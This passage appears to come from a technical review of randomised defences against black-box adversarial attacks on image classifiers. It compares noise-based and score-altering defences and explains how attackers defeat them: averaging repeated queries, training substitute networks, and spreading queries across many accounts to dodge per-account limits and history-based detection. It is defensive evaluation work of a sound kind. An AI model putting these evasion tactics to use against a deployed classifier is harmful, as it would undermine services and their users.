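Without noise, HopSkipJump succeeded on 89% of these images with 10,000 queries. The noise therefore made HopSkipJump need more than twenty times as many queries. This is weaker evidence that the noise protects against a label-only attacker who plans for random labels, because PopSkipJump needed a million queries per image only under much stronger randomness.

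They also argue that averaging can't recover the noise-free output, because a network isn't linear. In their example, F(x) = x·x, noise raises the average output by dσ², which is about 15 for a 224 × 224 photograph at σ = 0.01. But this increase is the same for every image, so it cancels when an attacker compares the outputs for two images. More generally, the attacker is trying to fool the noisy system, so that system's average output is the right thing to measure.

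### Noise in hidden features

Nguyen and colleagues add the noise to the activations of a hidden layer. If the noise is Gaussian and is added to the last hidden layer, its effect on the margin depends only on σ and the last layer's weights, regardless of how sharply the network's scores change around the image. As with dropout in the last layer, an attacker who averages the answers ends up attacking the undefended network.

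They tested averaging on CIFAR-10 with two networks, using 5 or 10 answers per point. The query budget was either 1,000 in total or 1,000 times the number of repeats. Averaging weakened the defence even with the smaller budget, though hidden noise still did better than input noise. Clean accuracy fell. Their label-only results, described earlier, came from attacks designed for repeatable labels.

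A later comparison by Dashtbani and colleagues is less clear-cut. With 10,000 queries on ImageNet, Square succeeded on 78% of images under hidden noise, which lowered accuracy by 0.2 points, and on 75% under input noise of 0.02, which lowered it by 2.1 points. On VGG-16, a CIFAR-10 network, Square succeeded on 54% under hidden noise and 55% under input noise, but hidden noise lowered accuracy by 3 points and input noise by only 0.5. The right strength for hidden noise also varied almost ninefold between networks, so a designer has to tune it for each one.

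### Defences that change the scores and keep the label

Three defences from 2026 avoid the loss of accuracy by altering only the scores:

- **Random Logit Scaling** is the method of Dashtbani and colleagues described earlier, with a random factor between, for example, 0.5 and 1,000.
- **Dashed Line Defense**, by Fu and colleagues, divides the possible margins into narrow bands. In alternate bands the reported margin rises when the true one falls, so an attacker can't tell whether a lower number means progress.
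- **Gradient confusion**, by Javeri and colleagues, adjusts the returned probabilities so that their gradient points away from the direction that would help an attacker. It adds about 15% to the running time.

The last two are deterministic as deployed. Against all three, a decision-based attacker faces an ordinary deterministic network. Fu and colleagues say their method "neither helps nor harms" in that setting.

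This limits the protection more than the score-based results suggest. Against Random Logit Scaling on ImageNet, with an l2 limit of 5 and 10,000 queries, the best score-based attack succeeded on at most 68% of images. HopSkipJump, which uses only labels, succeeded on 88% in tests by Byun and colleagues with the same limits and the same type of network. An attacker who finds the scores useless can therefore do better by ignoring them.

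The scores may also still be useful to an attacker. When Square averaged 25 answers per point, its success on CIFAR-10 rose to between 62% and 76%, depending on the range of factors. Dashtbani and colleagues base their claim of robustness on a different test, in which raising the limit from 5,000 to 10,000 queries added only about 2 points to the attack's success. A more obvious attack than averaging would use the ratios between score differences. A common factor leaves these ratios unchanged, so the attacker would see no randomness unless the probabilities had been rounded to 0 or 1.

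Javeri and colleagues tested gradient confusion against two adaptive attacks, one that uses averaging and one that switches direction when it stops making progress. The more successful one fooled an ImageNet network on 30% of images, compared with 34% for the ordinary Square attack in their main l-infinity test. An adaptive attack that does worse than an ordinary one probably isn't well adapted, and averaging can't help against a deterministic defence.

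Input noise affects both score-based and decision-based attackers, but it also changes some of the labels honest users receive. The drop in accuracy understates how many labels change, because noise corrects some errors while causing others. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Byun and colleagues, noise that changed 2.1% of labels lowered accuracy by only 0.8 percentage points. The score-altering methods instead affect users who rely on confidence values. A service whose users need only the label can avoid this problem, and prevent score-based attacks, by not returning scores.

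### Input noise as the newer papers measure it

All three 2026 papers use the defence of Qin and colleagues as a baseline. This table compares Square's success on ImageNet at an l-infinity limit of 0.05:

| Source | Query limit | No defence | σ = 0.01 | σ = 0.02 | Accuracy lost, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues | 10,000 | 100% | – | 90% | 1.9 at 0.02 |
| Dashtbani and colleagues | 10,000 | 100% | 86% | 75% | 0.9 and 2.1 |
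| Fu and colleagues | 2,500 | 98% | 54% | 47% | 2.6 and 4.2 |
| Javeri and colleagues | 1,000 | 99% | 83% | – | 0.2 at 0.01 |

Fu and colleagues used a wider network and started only from images it had labelled correctly, so their accuracy figures reflect every correct label that the noise changed but no errors that it corrected.

Fu and colleagues report the best results for small noise, although they were promoting a rival defence. A stricter rule for counting chance errors as successful attacks might explain this. None of their three adaptive attacks averaged repeated answers, so they didn't test the noise against its most obvious weakness. Dashtbani and colleagues tested averaging on CIFAR-10. When the Square attack averaged 25 answers per point, it succeeded on 97% of images at σ = 0.01 and 95% at σ = 0.02. The successful attacks took about 1,270 queries on average.

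### When one set of queries serves many attacks

The query-limit argument assumes that an attacker needs a separate set of queries for each image. Mahmood and colleagues tested an adaptive attacker who instead sends training images to the defended classifier, records the labels, and trains a substitute network on them. White-box attacks on the substitute then produce adversarial images that may also fool the original. Labelling all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images once takes 50,000 queries. After that, the attacker queries the classifier only to submit finished adversarial images. The labelling queries are also different, ordinary pictures, so they don't look like an attack.

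Random labels probably do little to stop an attacker from training a substitute network on the classifier's answers, because occasional errors spread over thousands of images tend to average out in training. Mahmood and colleagues tested nine defences, including BaRT, on CIFAR-10 and a set of clothing images, with attackers who had between 1% and 100% of the training data. Seven of the nine improved security by less than 25% over an undefended network. The team used substitute networks for its attacks partly because of claims that label-only attacks perform poorly on randomised models, so the study doesn't show how many direct queries BaRT would withstand.

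Byun and colleagues found a similar weakness in small noise. An attack that combined queries with gradients from substitute networks succeeded on 61% of ImageNet photographs against noise of σ = 0.01, and had already reached that rate after 5,000 queries.

### What a defender should calculate

Most papers report the average number of queries over successful attacks only. The attacker also pays for failures, so the useful figure is

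queries per success = all queries sent / number of successes.

In the ImageNet test by Javeri and colleagues, the Square attack without a defence succeeded on 99.5% of images, using an average of 134 queries when it succeeded and the full 1,000 when it failed. Including the queries used on failures, it needed 139 queries per success. Noise of 0.01 raised this to 324, slightly more than double, but both counts are low.

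In tests by Byun and colleagues with 5,000 queries per image, the same noise raised the figure for HopSkipJump from about 7,800 to 78,000. This tenfold increase is probably an overestimate, because the attack wasn't designed for random labels. A defender should judge the noise by the attack that succeeds with the fewest queries, including attacks that average answers or ignore the scores.

For honest users, the 2.6-point drop in accuracy that Fu and colleagues report at noise of 0.01 means about 26,000 more wrong answers per million. In return, an attacker using Square would need about 185 more queries per successful attack.

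Whether an attacker can make enough queries depends on how many accounts can share them. Suppose a service allows each account 1,000 queries a day. If each success takes 324 queries, one account can still fool the classifier on three images a day. If each takes 78,000, one account needs 78 days for a single image, but a hundred accounts need less than a day. The queries in these attacks don't have to come from the same account, so a limit per account protects the classifier only if accounts are hard to obtain. The service could instead look for series of similar images across all accounts. Qin and colleagues warn that an attacker can spread such a series over a long period, which forces the service to store and compare a long history of queries.
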